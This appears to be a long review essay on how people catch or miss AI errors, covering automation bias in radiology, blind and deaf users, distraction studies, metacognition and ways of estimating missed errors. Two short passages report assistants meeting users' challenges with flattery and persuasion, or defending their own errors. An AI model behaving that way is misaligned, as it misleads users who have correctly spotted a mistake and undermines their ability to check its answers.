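More experienced doctors seem to resist wrong advice better, although they are far from immune. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale for the likelihood of breast cancer. The radiologists were shown suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the system credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

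| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see little benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still right in fewer than half of those cases.

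Correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the first column, so the gap between the two columns doesn't reflect only the harm done by wrong ones. The suggestions were also simple categories, not text from a language model. Still, other research suggests that wrong advice can do harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, whose accuracy fell significantly below baseline when the AI's recommendation was wrong.

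### Everyday tasks and published writing

People who suspect an error in an everyday task sometimes accept it anyway. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Blanchard and colleagues had 77 people solve quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips with an assistant. The researchers had inserted plausible misinformation into its answers. Participants who relied on it heavily often copied whole paragraphs and started without first understanding the task. Some hesitated over the misinformation but then accepted it.

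Users can also get bad results without missing an error by the assistant. Blanchard and colleagues discuss a randomised study in which 1,298 members of the public used older language models to assess ten medical scenarios. The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when the researchers tested them alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their ordinary resources. Much of the problem therefore lay in the exchange between the person and the model. Researchers who recorded only the final answers could mistake this for a failure to detect fabrications.

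Fabrications also get past people whose work depends on accuracy. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects reality. Earlier in 2026, a reporter who covered AI lost his job for publishing invented quotations in a story about an AI agent. Such cases show that knowing about the problem isn't enough to prevent it, but they don't show how common it is, because they became public only after someone caught the error.

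Questioning the assistant may not help either. Axios describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group challenged answers they thought were wrong. The model often responded with flattery and other persuasion instead of a correction. This could convince a user who has correctly spotted an error that the answer was right, so checking another source is safer than asking the same assistant whether it is sure.

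### When users cannot see or hear the evidence

Blind people often can't compare an AI description of an object with the object itself, which may be why they ask for one. Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, asked 12 blind and low-vision people to identify the errors of an object recognition system. The participants varied the viewpoint, background and object size in their photographs, but they found only about half of the errors. They did not do significantly better when they repeated the task.

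These participants were looking for errors, so half may be an optimistic figure for daily life. In interviews, many said they preferred to review errors on their own, although they worried about misrecognised objects. This preference makes sense because, although a sighted helper could settle most questions quickly, one may not be available, and the user may not want to show them a bank letter or a medicine.

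The other substitutes for sight have drawbacks too. Taking another photograph takes only a few seconds, but the system may repeat its mistake, and two matching answers can make the user more confident in a false description. Using a second app takes longer, and that app may have been trained on similar images. Touch doesn't depend on the software, but it can only distinguish a can from a box, not a can of soup from a can of beans. Given these drawbacks, a user might reasonably accept an unchecked description of a soup can but not of a pill bottle.

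Deaf people face a similar problem with automatic captions, because they can't check them against the sound. O'Kane and colleagues mention a speech recognition system that changed the instructed time for wearing an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. A hearing patient could have noticed the error immediately, but a deaf patient reading it as a caption would have to know, or ask, how long people usually wear the device.

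The review also notes that speech recognition often misses or misrecognises short sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which can mean yes and no. A caption with the wrong one would still read naturally. Speech recognition also appears to be less accurate for people with speech impairments. People who dictate because they can't easily type may have more mistakes to fix and need more effort to fix each one.

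### Who has to catch the error?

Courts have mostly held lawyers responsible for citations that AI invented. According to Blanchard and colleagues, judges treat these citations as a lawyer's professional failure to verify sources, not as a tool's excusable error. In the Canadian case *Zhang v Chen*, a lawyer submitted citations invented by ChatGPT in a child custody dispute, and the court ordered the lawyer to pay costs and audit all their files. By 14 May 2026, a public database listed 1,434 cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations.

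Lawyers have this duty whether or not they sense that something is wrong. A lawyer who looks up every citation will discover when a case doesn't exist, however convincing its name. But the rule works only if lawyers check even when they are busy, and the database shows that many don't.

Customers misled by a company's chatbot may have more protection. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger misleading information, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible. It did not require the passenger to have noticed the mistake, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

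O'Kane and colleagues explain that NHS England's guidance on AI scribes makes a risk assessment by the organisation a condition of safe deployment. Once a scribe is in use, though, the main protection against an error in any one note is review by the clinician who approves the note, and this works only if the clinician notices the error.

Clinicians seem to accept this responsibility, though uneasily. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, junior doctors who had seen AI-generated notes in a simulation expected to be individually responsible for reviewing and approving them. One said, "You need to go back and review everything before it can be used." In *Ambient AI in primary care*, half of the GPs who used scribes were slightly concerned about the legal risks.

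Axios cites a March 2026 paper on service workers who failed to validate AI-generated content. The main reason was that no one was paying attention to the errors. This suggests that some workers can check but see no consequence if they don't.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. This requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The duty doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot that someone uses to draft an email.

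Article 14 of the Act requires that the people in charge of oversight be able to remain aware of automation bias. But the final safeguard is still a person who recognises a wrong output and intervenes. Awareness may not be enough for that, since wrong recommendations misled even the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial.

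## Do people know how much they have missed?

People mostly don't know how many errors they have missed. They can't remember an error they never noticed, so they guess from what they believe about the assistant and themselves. In one driving experiment, distracted drivers' guesses about their own errors were right on average but unrelated to how many errors each driver had made.

### An error without a trace

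A user who notices a fabrication remembers the surprise or the trouble of fixing it. The manager who accepted the invented 18% fall in complaints remembers only reading a figure, as she would if it were correct. A colleague may later ask her where it came from, but many errors never come up again.

Suppose a user has noticed n errors and catches a share H of all errors. Leaving false alarms aside, the number missed is about

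n × (1 − H) / H

A user who noticed three errors has missed one if they notice 75% of errors, three if they notice 50%, and nine if they notice 25%. The user can't work out this rate from the session, because that would require knowing how many errors they missed. They have to estimate it from something else, such as the assistant's reputation or their view of themselves as a careful reader.

Estimating missed errors is a particular problem for busy people. If an assistant makes 12 errors and a user catches half of them, the user notices six and can correctly infer another six. If the same user catches only a quarter of 12 errors on a hectic day, they notice three. If they still believe that they catch half, they will infer only three more and conclude that the assistant made six errors, half as many as before, although only their attention has changed.

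### Driving with and without a phone call

The closest experimental test is a driving study. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 100 undergraduates to drive through a simulated city either without a phone or while talking to a friend or relative on a hands-free one. The drive covered about eight kilometres, took about 20 minutes and included 12 potentially hazardous situations, such as a crosswalk partly hidden by a truck. An experimenter behind the cab tallied each driver's errors on a checklist, and the students filled in the same checklist from memory straight after the drive. They also rated how safely they had driven and how well they could drive while doing something else.

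Students on the phone made significantly more serious errors, which included everything on the checklist except speeding and failing to signal. They made 5.80 on average and recalled 5.86. Although these averages were close, the correlations with each student's actual number of serious errors did not indicate accurate self-knowledge.

| What students reported | Correlation without a call | Correlation with a call | p-value for the difference |
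|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of their driving | −.37 | .25 | .002 |
| Number of serious errors | .40 | .05 | .077 |
| Ability to drive while distracted | −.32 | .13 | .027 |

When students drove without a phone call, those who made more serious errors recalled more of them and rated their driving as less safe. Neither relationship held when students drove during a call, and those who made the most errors tended, if anything, to think they had driven more safely.

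Sanbonmatsu and colleagues consider the accurate average a coincidence. People generally expect phones to impair driving, and the students on the phone rated their own driving about one standard deviation less safe than the other students rated theirs. The students on the phone seem to have applied this belief to themselves, which lowered the group's ratings but did not distinguish the good drivers from the bad. In Chen and Kristensson's study, the average counts were far too low, but even an accurate average would not have shown that individual users knew what they had missed.

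The evidence is stronger for the safety ratings than for memory, because the two correlations for recalled errors did not differ significantly and their approximate 95% intervals overlap (.14 to .61 without a call and −.23 to .32 with one). Even the students without a call had only modest self-knowledge. They did not track their minor errors at all, and their recall of serious ones left most of the variation between drivers unexplained.

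#### On a test track

In *Awareness of Performance Decrements Due to Distraction in Younger and Older Drivers*, Horrey, Lesch and Garabet report a similar failure in a real vehicle. Forty people drove a minivan around a closed track, with and without a phone task in which they heard a number every seven seconds and added it to the previous one. When a traffic light changed, they had to stop before a line. They failed to do so 26% of the time when only driving and 48% of the time when also adding numbers.

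After each block of laps, drivers rated their own performance. The researchers correlated each driver's reported drop in performance with the measured drop, for three driving measures and two kinds of phone. Five of the six correlations were close to zero. The sixth, for stopping during the hands-free task, was −.38, so drivers who thought the task had barely affected their stopping tended to be those it had affected most. That correlation was .71 for older men and −.91 for younger men, but each group had only about ten people, so these figures may not be reliable.

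This experiment is weaker evidence that distraction causes poor self-knowledge, because it doesn't show how well the same drivers judged themselves when they were only driving. Each score is also a difference between two imprecise measurements, which pulls correlations towards zero.

Horrey and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment in which Lesch and Hancock asked drivers how confident they were about dealing with distracting tasks, then tested them on a track. Women's confidence was unrelated to how well they drove while distracted, and the mismatch was greatest among older drivers. Because the drivers rated themselves before the test, their ratings can't show whether distraction hid any errors from them. The ratings do show that people's general beliefs about themselves can be a poor guide to their performance, and a user who missed an error has little else to judge by.

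#### From drivers to AI users

These drivers were judging their own errors, not a machine's. A driver knows what they meant to do and can feel the car drift. Someone reading an assistant's answer didn't produce it and gets no such signal, so its errors should be harder to sense. But the answer stays on the screen, so a reader with time can reread it, whereas a driver can't replay the last junction.

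Distraction causes drivers to make errors and hides those errors from them, so the worst drivers may be the least aware. But an AI assistant makes errors however busy the user is, so a group of busy users might still report more errors when there are more, even though they notice a smaller share of them. The driving results apply better to the errors that users miss, because missing an error is the user's own failure, and the distraction that causes it may also keep the user from realising how poorly they are checking.

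### Does a second task reduce insight?

Laboratory researchers disagree about whether a second task makes people worse at judging their own performance. The question is hard to settle because a second task usually makes people less accurate too. When people have only a faint impression to go on, their right and wrong answers feel much the same, so their confidence becomes a poorer guide to whether they are right, even if they are still as good at judging themselves.

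To separate the two, researchers use a measure called meta-d'. They take a person's confidence ratings and calculate what sensitivity (d') someone with ideal insight would need to produce them. Dividing this by the person's real sensitivity gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d' / d'

A ratio of 1 means that a person's confidence reflects all the information behind their judgements. Someone with a d' of 2 and a meta-d' of 1 has a ratio of 0.5. Their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones only as well as we would expect from someone with a d' of 1.

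#### Evidence for a cost

In *Manipulation of working memory contents selectively impairs metacognitive sensitivity*, Maniscalco and Lau (2015) analysed two experiments with a total of 51 students. On each trial, students saw one or four letters and had to alphabetise them mentally. A faint striped pattern then appeared for a thirtieth of a second on the left or right of the screen. Students said which side it was on, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and answered a question about the letters.

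Remembering four letters instead of one made students worse at locating the pattern and made their confidence less informative, but the M-ratio, which measures how informative confidence is relative to task performance, did not fall significantly. It did fall when the four letters needed a lot of sorting.

| Letters to remember | M-ratio, first experiment | M-ratio, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
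| One letter | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Four letters, nearly in order | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Four letters, badly scrambled | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Students judged the pattern no less accurately with scrambled letters than with letters that were nearly in order. Maniscalco and Lau conclude that reworking information in memory interferes with insight, whereas merely storing it does not. Average confidence also stayed about the same, so students would have had no general feeling of doubt to warn them, even though they were less sure when they were right and surer when they were wrong than on the one-letter trials.

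Students remembered the scrambled letters as accurately as the others and answered questions about them as quickly. This is puzzling, because if sorting the scrambled letters was so demanding, we would expect performance on the memory task to suffer as well.

#### Evidence against one

Konishi and colleagues found no such decline in four experiments with 87 people, published in 2020 as *Resilience of perceptual metacognition in a dual-task paradigm*. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots, judged its main colour, its direction of movement or both, and rated their confidence in each judgement. Judging both made them worse at the colour task, but their M-ratios did not fall in either task and rose in one.

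A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean better insight. In an experiment in *Cognitive Control and Metacognition*, conflicting information made people less accurate without lowering their meta-d' overall, so the ratio rose because its denominator had shrunk. The paper warns against reading this as an improvement in self-monitoring.

The same research group later used a different design and found that multitasking impaired people's judgment of their own performance. In *Multitasking costs on metacognition in a triple-task paradigm*, participants followed a moving dot with a cursor, identified pictures that flashed up and listened for repeated numbers, either one task at a time or all three together. About every 15 seconds, they estimated how well they had just done. With three tasks at once, their estimates tracked their performance less closely in every task. This happened even in the dot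 task, where they performed as well as before, so poorer performance can't explain why their estimates got worse.

Other experiments also had mixed results. In *Restricted Access to Working Memory Does Not Prevent Cumulative Score Improvement*, extra demands on memory did not significantly affect people's insight, which was fairly low in every condition. In *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, a second task that required inferring other people's mental states made confidence ratings less accurate, although the researchers acknowledge that any second task might have done so.

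These results may be compatible. In the dots experiment, participants made two quick judgements about one display and rated each as they made it. In the scrambled-letters experiment, they did mental work on something unrelated, and in the three-task experiment, they looked back over a stretch of time. Someone who reviews an AI summary while drafting an email, and is later asked how it went, is more like the people in the last two experiments. So being busy probably reduces a user's insight, but the three-task result comes from only 17 people, and nobody in these experiments judged a machine's work.

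### Confidence with AI help

In two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT thought they had done much better than they had. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 246 people in the first experiment attempted 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once for each. On average they got about 13 right but believed they had got 17 right, so they thought they had made three errors when they had made about seven.

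With ChatGPT's help, participants scored about three points more than people who had taken the same test without it, but ChatGPT alone scored higher still. Most participants pasted the questions in and accepted the answers without much challenge, and their confidence was high whether they were right or wrong. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately.

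In the second experiment, 452 people were split into groups with and without ChatGPT and offered a bonus for estimating their own scores correctly. They still overestimated their scores. Among people working alone, the weakest overestimated themselves the most, as psychologists usually find. Among those with ChatGPT, strong and weak performers overestimated themselves by similar amounts, possibly because ChatGPT supplied so many of the answers that scores no longer depended much on a person's own ability. Knowing their ability would then have done little to help people estimate their scores.

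Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a fluent explanation makes people feel they have understood a problem, without the struggle that would normally warn them of an error. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes the same mechanism and says that novices are especially prone to it.

However, using AI doesn't always make people worse at judging their own performance. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared 704 people who had no AI, AI alone or AI with various aids. On a six-question final test, every group underestimated its scores on average. The groups did not differ significantly in how accurate their predictions were or in how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The study is about losing skills to AI, so its test probably measured what people could do on their own. People may judge their own ability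 reasonably well after using AI and still misjudge the answers it gives them.

#### Following wrong answers

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from delegating part of a task while still thinking about the rest, and argue that people who surrender may not know when they have done so.

In the first experiment, people with the assistant rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people without it. The assistant was wrong about half the time, so it raised average accuracy by only about 5 points, while confidence rose by 12. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to receive more wrong answers.

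In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately. They answered 74% of questions correctly when the assistant was accurate and 38% when it was faulty, but their confidence was practically the same. Still, every extra 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right, which would raise an even chance of a correct answer to 55%. Confidence may have reflected how well people understood a question, but not whether the assistant had misled them.

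People rejected wrong answers somewhat more often than right ones. If we count rejecting an answer as calling it wrong, we can roughly estimate sensitivity for each condition from the published rates.

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Approximate d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20% | 7% | 0.6 |
| Second experiment, no deadline | 25% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Second experiment, 30-second deadline | 28% | 33% | −0.1 |
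| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 20% | 12% | 0.3 |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 42% | 8% | 1.2 |

People under the deadline rejected more right answers, perhaps because some ran out of time, but they did not follow wrong answers more often. They seemed worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Faulty advice also did about as much harm with the deadline as without it. Hurried people may therefore be no more inclined to surrender to the AI than people with plenty of time, although they did worse overall.

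Payment and feedback together made a large difference. The experiment can't separate their effects, but being told straight away that an answer was wrong obviously lets people remember an error they would otherwise not have noticed.

However, these rates probably overstate surrender. They cover only questions on which people chose to consult the assistant, and its faulty answers were the tempting ones that many people give anyway. People without an assistant answered wrongly more than half the time. Someone who had already settled on the tempting answer before seeing the assistant's identical one would count as having followed it. The drop in accuracy that a faulty assistant caused in the first experiment is better evidence that it changed people's minds.

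### Time saved and effort felt

People also misjudge how much work an assistant saves them. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,237 Americans using 24 short tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medallists, finding spelling errors and summarising an article. One group of 401 predicted how long the tasks would take alone or with help. The other 836 did the tasks, alone or with GPT-4o.

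People expected AI to save 68.5 seconds per task, but working with it took about as long overall as working alone, although it did save about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. On average, people accurately predicted how long they would take alone, but they underestimated their time with AI by almost a minute. The worst case was a logic problem on which they expected AI to save more than two minutes. GPT-4o's long, confusing answers made the problem take almost two minutes longer instead.

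Participants nevertheless found the tasks less demanding with AI, rating them 0.61 points lower on a 7-point scale in a five-question version of the NASA-TLX. Yu and colleagues suggest that this feeling of ease may be one reason people overestimate the time AI saves. As in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, familiarity with AI didn't help. Heavier users' prediction errors were just as large as lighter users'.

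In the experiment, participants felt they put in less effort even when they spent no less time. If felt effort is a poor guide to how long a task took, which anyone can check on a clock, it is unlikely to be a good guide to errors the person never saw. The experiment doesn't show that people misremember how long they spent, because one group made the predictions and another did the tasks. It also provides no direct evidence about missed fabrications, since the researchers analysed only acceptable answers.

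### What confidence, effort and satisfaction reveal

People were confident whether or not the AI had misled them, so a high overall level of confidence is almost no help in detecting missed errors. Comparing one person's ratings is more useful, because an answer the user is surer of is somewhat more likely to be right. A team with time for only a few checks could therefore start with the answers its members doubt most. Many fabrications would still go unnoticed, because users often feel sure of the errors they miss.

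Low effort doesn't mean that users caught the errors either, as the medical students who overlooked dangerous medicines showed. High effort can come from careful checking, but also from repairing errors or from other work.

Users can even be more satisfied when they miss more errors. Suppose an assistant makes ten errors for each of two users, and one catches six while the other catches two. If every error they notice annoys them equally, the second user will be happier despite missing twice as many. Low satisfaction can still reveal an assistant whose errors are obvious, as in Chen and Kristensson's city scene, where participants trusted the assistant least. But when a company's satisfaction scores rise after a busy month, the assistant may have improved, or its users may have had less time to find its mistakes.

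## Can user reports serve as an error detector?

User reports are good for discovering new kinds of error, but they are a poor safeguard against any particular one. Companies can also use them to estimate how often an assistant makes errors, but only if someone has measured what share of errors users report. Without that number, 20 reports could mean 200 errors or none.

### Catching a particular error

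A report can prevent harm only if a user notices the error, decides to report it and does so before anyone acts on the error. Some errors are lost at each step, and the losses compound. If users notice half of an assistant's errors and report a tenth of those, they report only 5% of all errors.

A large audience can make up for a low reporting rate when everyone sees the same error. If an airline's website shows the same wrong baggage rule to 100 readers and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will report it, assuming they act independently. But an assistant usually writes a new answer for each person, so a fabrication may have only one reader and a 2% chance of being reported.

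Even people whose job includes reporting problems leave most of them unreported. The US health department's Office of Inspector General estimated that hospital incident reports captured only 14% of the events that harmed patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. The analysis used a random sample of 780 patients (Roehr, 2012, *US hospital incident reporting systems do not capture most adverse events*). Reviewers looked for harm in the patients' medical records, so they didn't depend on staff to report it. The true share may be below 14%, because records can't show harm that nobody wrote down.

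Hospital administrators said that staff had not considered 61% of all events reportable, which accounted for most of the gap. Another 25% were events of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. AI users may also disagree with researchers about what counts as an error. Participants in Chen and Kristensson's study, for example, may not have considered it an error when a chair slightly overlapped a table.

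AI users tend not to comment on the answers they get. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) had 146 people plan trips, meals, gifts and courses of study with various assistants. Participants gave the assistant no feedback in 72% of the 2,124 conversations, only praise in 25%, and some criticism in 3.3%. Yet in questionnaires afterwards, they gave the advice less than full marks for practical usefulness in 41% of conversations. A low mark doesn't always mean that the assistant made an error, but a company that took silence for approval would have missed most of this dissatisfaction. The study did not test feedback buttons, which people may use more often than they type comments.

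### From reports to an error rate

The formula for the expected number of reports, R = H × E + F × (N − E), also works in reverse. Here H is the share of errors that users report, not just notice, and F is the share of correct outputs they wrongly report. Solving for the number of errors, E, among N outputs gives

E = (R − F × N) / (H − F)

The numerator is the number of reports beyond those we would expect if every output were correct. The denominator is how much more likely an error is to prompt a report than a correct output is. The formula works only if H is greater than F.

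The table shows how many errors 20 reports in 1,000 outputs would imply.

| Share of errors reported (H) | No false alarms | F = 1% | F = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 errors | about 20 | 0 |
| 10% | 200 errors | about 111 | 0 |

Even a false alarm rate of 2% would account for all 20 reports. A company can filter out false alarms by checking just the 20 reported outputs. If 10 are genuine errors, it can divide 10 by H and ignore F. It can't find H the same way, because the errors that users missed are among the 980 outputs that nobody reported.

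This makes trends hard to interpret. Suppose that users report half of all errors (H = 50%) and raise no false alarms, so 20 reports in a month mean 40 errors. The next month, the assistant produces the same number of outputs, but reports fall to 10. If H is still 50%, errors have halved to 20. If a heavier workload has cut H to 25%, there are still 40 errors. If it has cut H to 10%, there are now 100 errors, so the assistant has got much worse even though reports have halved.

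### Planting errors to measure what users miss

Researchers can measure H, the share of errors that users flag, by planting errors and counting the ones users flag. Suppose they plant 50 and users flag 15, so H is about 30%. The same users also flag 24 real errors, which the researchers confirm. If users flag real errors at the same rate as planted ones, there are about 24 / 0.3 = 80 real errors, 56 of which nobody flagged.

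This estimate is rough. With only 50 planted errors, the true value of H could plausibly be from 19% to 44%, which would mean about 55 to 126 real errors.

The method also assumes that planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones. If they are easier, H will be too high and the estimate of real errors too low. For example, if users caught only 20% of the real errors, there would be 120 real errors, not the estimated 80. If planted errors are harder to spot, the estimate will be too high. Researchers also need a separate H for each kind of error, because they learn little about how often users notice false claims of completed work by planting invented citations. And they have to remove every planted error before anyone relies on it.

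#### A working example at airports

Every day, airport X-ray systems insert pre-recorded images of bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items into the images of 1–4% of passengers' bags, a technique called threat image projection. When a screener suspects an item and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag's image again with the fake item removed. In the European Union, screeners who catch too few of these fake items must have extra training.

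*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the largest analysis of such data discussed here. It covers almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It compares the screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through security in their bags. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of finding the real item. Planted images can therefore help distinguish better screeners from worse ones.

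Planted images are less reliable as a measure of how much screeners miss. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a smaller share than they found of the planted images. Some planted images may be too easy to spot because they look artificial. In earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners considered about a third of planted images unrealistic. If screeners catch 90% of planted images but 79% of real items, an airport that finds 79 real items would estimate that there were about 88 when there were 100. The 79% also depends on how difficult the auditors made their tests.

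Measuring an individual also takes a lot of data. In the first half-year, each screener had to see 93 planted images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. In the last half-year, each had to see 189, because most screeners scored so high that their results were hard to tell apart. At this airport, 2.9% of bags contained a planted image, so a screener would see 100 of them in about 3,400 bags. At that rate, someone who reads 20 AI answers a day would need more than 170 working days to see 100 planted errors. A company could realistically estimate H for all its users together, but probably not for each person.

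Planting errors also changes the behaviour it measures. Airports plant images partly to make targets less rare, because people miss more of them when they are rare. If the same applies to AI users, those who know that some answers contain planted errors will probably catch more real ones too. Their H would then overestimate H for a product without planted errors.

#### Evidence that workload changes H

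Tests with planted images have also shown that screeners can miss more when they are busy. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), 22 screeners worked for up to an hour at a time instead of the usual 20 minutes. Their detection rate fell over the session only when they inspected many images per minute. The paper describes a similar result from an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images per minute, their detection rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

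The fall from 94% to 87% would reduce the number of items found by only 7%, which a manager could easily overlook, but the share of missed items more than doubled, from 6% to 13%. Without planted images, the airport wouldn't have known about either change.

It is less certain that the workload caused the decline. In the 2023 study, workload was the number of images a screener had inspected per minute, which depends partly on the screener. A screener who rushed would have had a high workload by this measure and might have missed more items because of the rushing. Other work also has different demands, and the prescribing experiment showed that a more complex task doesn't always make people miss more errors.

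### Two independent reviewers

Researchers can estimate the number of missed errors without planting any if two people review the same outputs separately. Suppose Ana finds 30 errors, Ben finds 24, and 12 of these are the same. Ana has found 12 of Ben's 24 errors, or half. If she found half of all errors, there must be 60 in total. In general,

E = (errors found by Ana × errors found by Ben) / errors found by both

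or 30 × 24 / 12 = 60. Together they found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different errors, so about 18 remain unseen. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. With so few errors in common, the estimate is again imprecise, and the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to about 75.

The calculation requires both reviewers to see the same outputs, work without consulting each other, and count only genuine errors. If Ana and Ben mistakenly flag different correct outputs, their separate totals rise but the number they have in common stays the same, so the estimate will be too high.

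Most importantly, Ben's chance of finding an error must not depend on whether Ana found it. This is unlikely with AI output because some fabrications are obvious and others fool almost everyone. Suppose there are 50 easy errors, of which each reviewer finds 80%, and 50 hard ones, of which each finds 10%. Each reviewer will find about 45 errors, and they will have about 32 or 33 in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives about 62 errors instead of 100, because both reviewers miss many of the same hard errors. Their close agreement also makes the estimate look more trustworthy than it is.

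The estimate will be too high if the reviewers specialise, because they will find few of the same errors. For example, Ana might concentrate on citations and Ben on figures. One remedy is to make a separate estimate for each kind of error.

One reviewer could be a user and the other an expert. They would at least know different things, since the user knows what they asked for and the expert knows the subject. But both could still miss a fluent, plausible fabrication.

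### Comparing assistants by what users notice

If users report a larger share of one assistant's errors than of another's, the assistant with more reports isn't necessarily worse. In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 116 students and employees at a German university who regularly used both ChatGPT and the university's own chatbot. At the time, both ran on GPT-4o, though users could switch the university's chatbot to another model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with statements such as that they had noticed the chatbot making up facts. Agreement averaged 3.85 for ChatGPT and 3.23 for the university's chatbot. The difference remained among the 68 people who had never switched models.

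The researchers then asked both chatbots 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test that targets common misconceptions. The university's chatbot answered 25 falsely and ChatGPT 19, although users had perceived ChatGPT as less accurate. Hannig and colleagues suggest that the university's logo and the lack of a warning in the chat window may have made users less alert. ChatGPT displayed a reminder below the text box that it could make mistakes, whereas the university showed its warning only on the login page.

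That explanation is possible, but the benchmark is too small to show that the university's chatbot was worse. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 7 percentage points in favour of the university's chatbot to 31 in favour of ChatGPT. Participants also used both chatbots most often to edit text, which has little in common with answering the benchmark's questions.

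Participants may also have had more opportunities to see ChatGPT fail. They used it more often, and it had been available for about two years longer, including when it ran on weaker models. The survey covered what they had noticed but not over what period. Participants said they were about equally cautious with both chatbots, which doesn't suggest that they had become less careful, although the questions on caution did not form a consistent scale.

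The study shows that users can perceive a clear difference between two services built on the same model, even when there is no good evidence that the one they criticise more makes more errors. It doesn't prove that branding hides errors, but a university that chose its chatbot by such ratings could easily pick the wrong one.

#### Who does the labelling?

In their conversation study, Wang and colleagues also compared hallucination rates in conversations with human users and with AI models simulating users. The human participants flagged hallucinations in their own conversations, while other people labelled the simulated ones. The rate of flagged hallucinations was significantly higher in the human conversations, and the researchers conclude that human users are more likely to detect them.

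But different people labelled the two sets of conversations, which may explain part of the difference. A person planning their own trip may care more about a wrong opening time than an outsider reading the chat. The outsider may be more thorough, though, or have a different idea of what counts as a hallucination.

The conversations also differed. Human participants talked to models from several companies, whereas simulated users talked only to OpenAI's GPT models. From the published averages, the assistants wrote about three times as much text per conversation for people as for simulated users, which gave them more opportunities to make errors. Wang and colleagues add that people asked for specifics, such as weather forecasts and web addresses, that the assistants often lacked. If so, the human conversations contained more hallucinations, and the higher rate is weak evidence of how well people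 detect them.

Outside labellers could have helped settle this by reviewing the human conversations too. Any remaining difference between the two sets of conversations would then not be due to who labelled them. The overlap between the users' flags and the labellers' could also have been used to estimate how many hallucinations both groups missed.

### Can behaviour reveal what reports leave out?

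Software can record how users treat an answer even when they never suspect an error. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* used a browser extension to log the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses of 77 people while they worked with an assistant that gave them planted misinformation. The researchers divided the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar stretches, and compared the groups with how much the misinformation affected each person's final work.

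| Behaviour | Task | Reliance on the misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs without editing | Planning a trip | High |
| Reading the task closely near the start | Summarising an article, planning a trip | Low |
| Going back to the assistant's answer three or four times in ten seconds | Ranking survival items | High |
| Scrolling quickly to an obvious place and pasting a long passage | Summarising an article | High |
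| Pausing for a long time, then typing a follow-up question to the assistant | Ranking survival items | High |

In the ranking task, people who kept rereading the assistant's answer were mostly copying it one item at a time rather than checking it. People who relied less on the assistant read its answer first and then ranked the items on their own. Long pauses weren't a sign of successful checking either, because people who hesitated often took their doubts to the same assistant, which defended its errors.

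Opening a source is a more direct sign of checking. The five patterns don't include it, although participants had a search engine beside the assistant. A user who never opened a source probably didn't check the answer against it. Opening the source shows only that they could have checked, since many students in the prescribing experiment opened the right drug reference and still missed the error.

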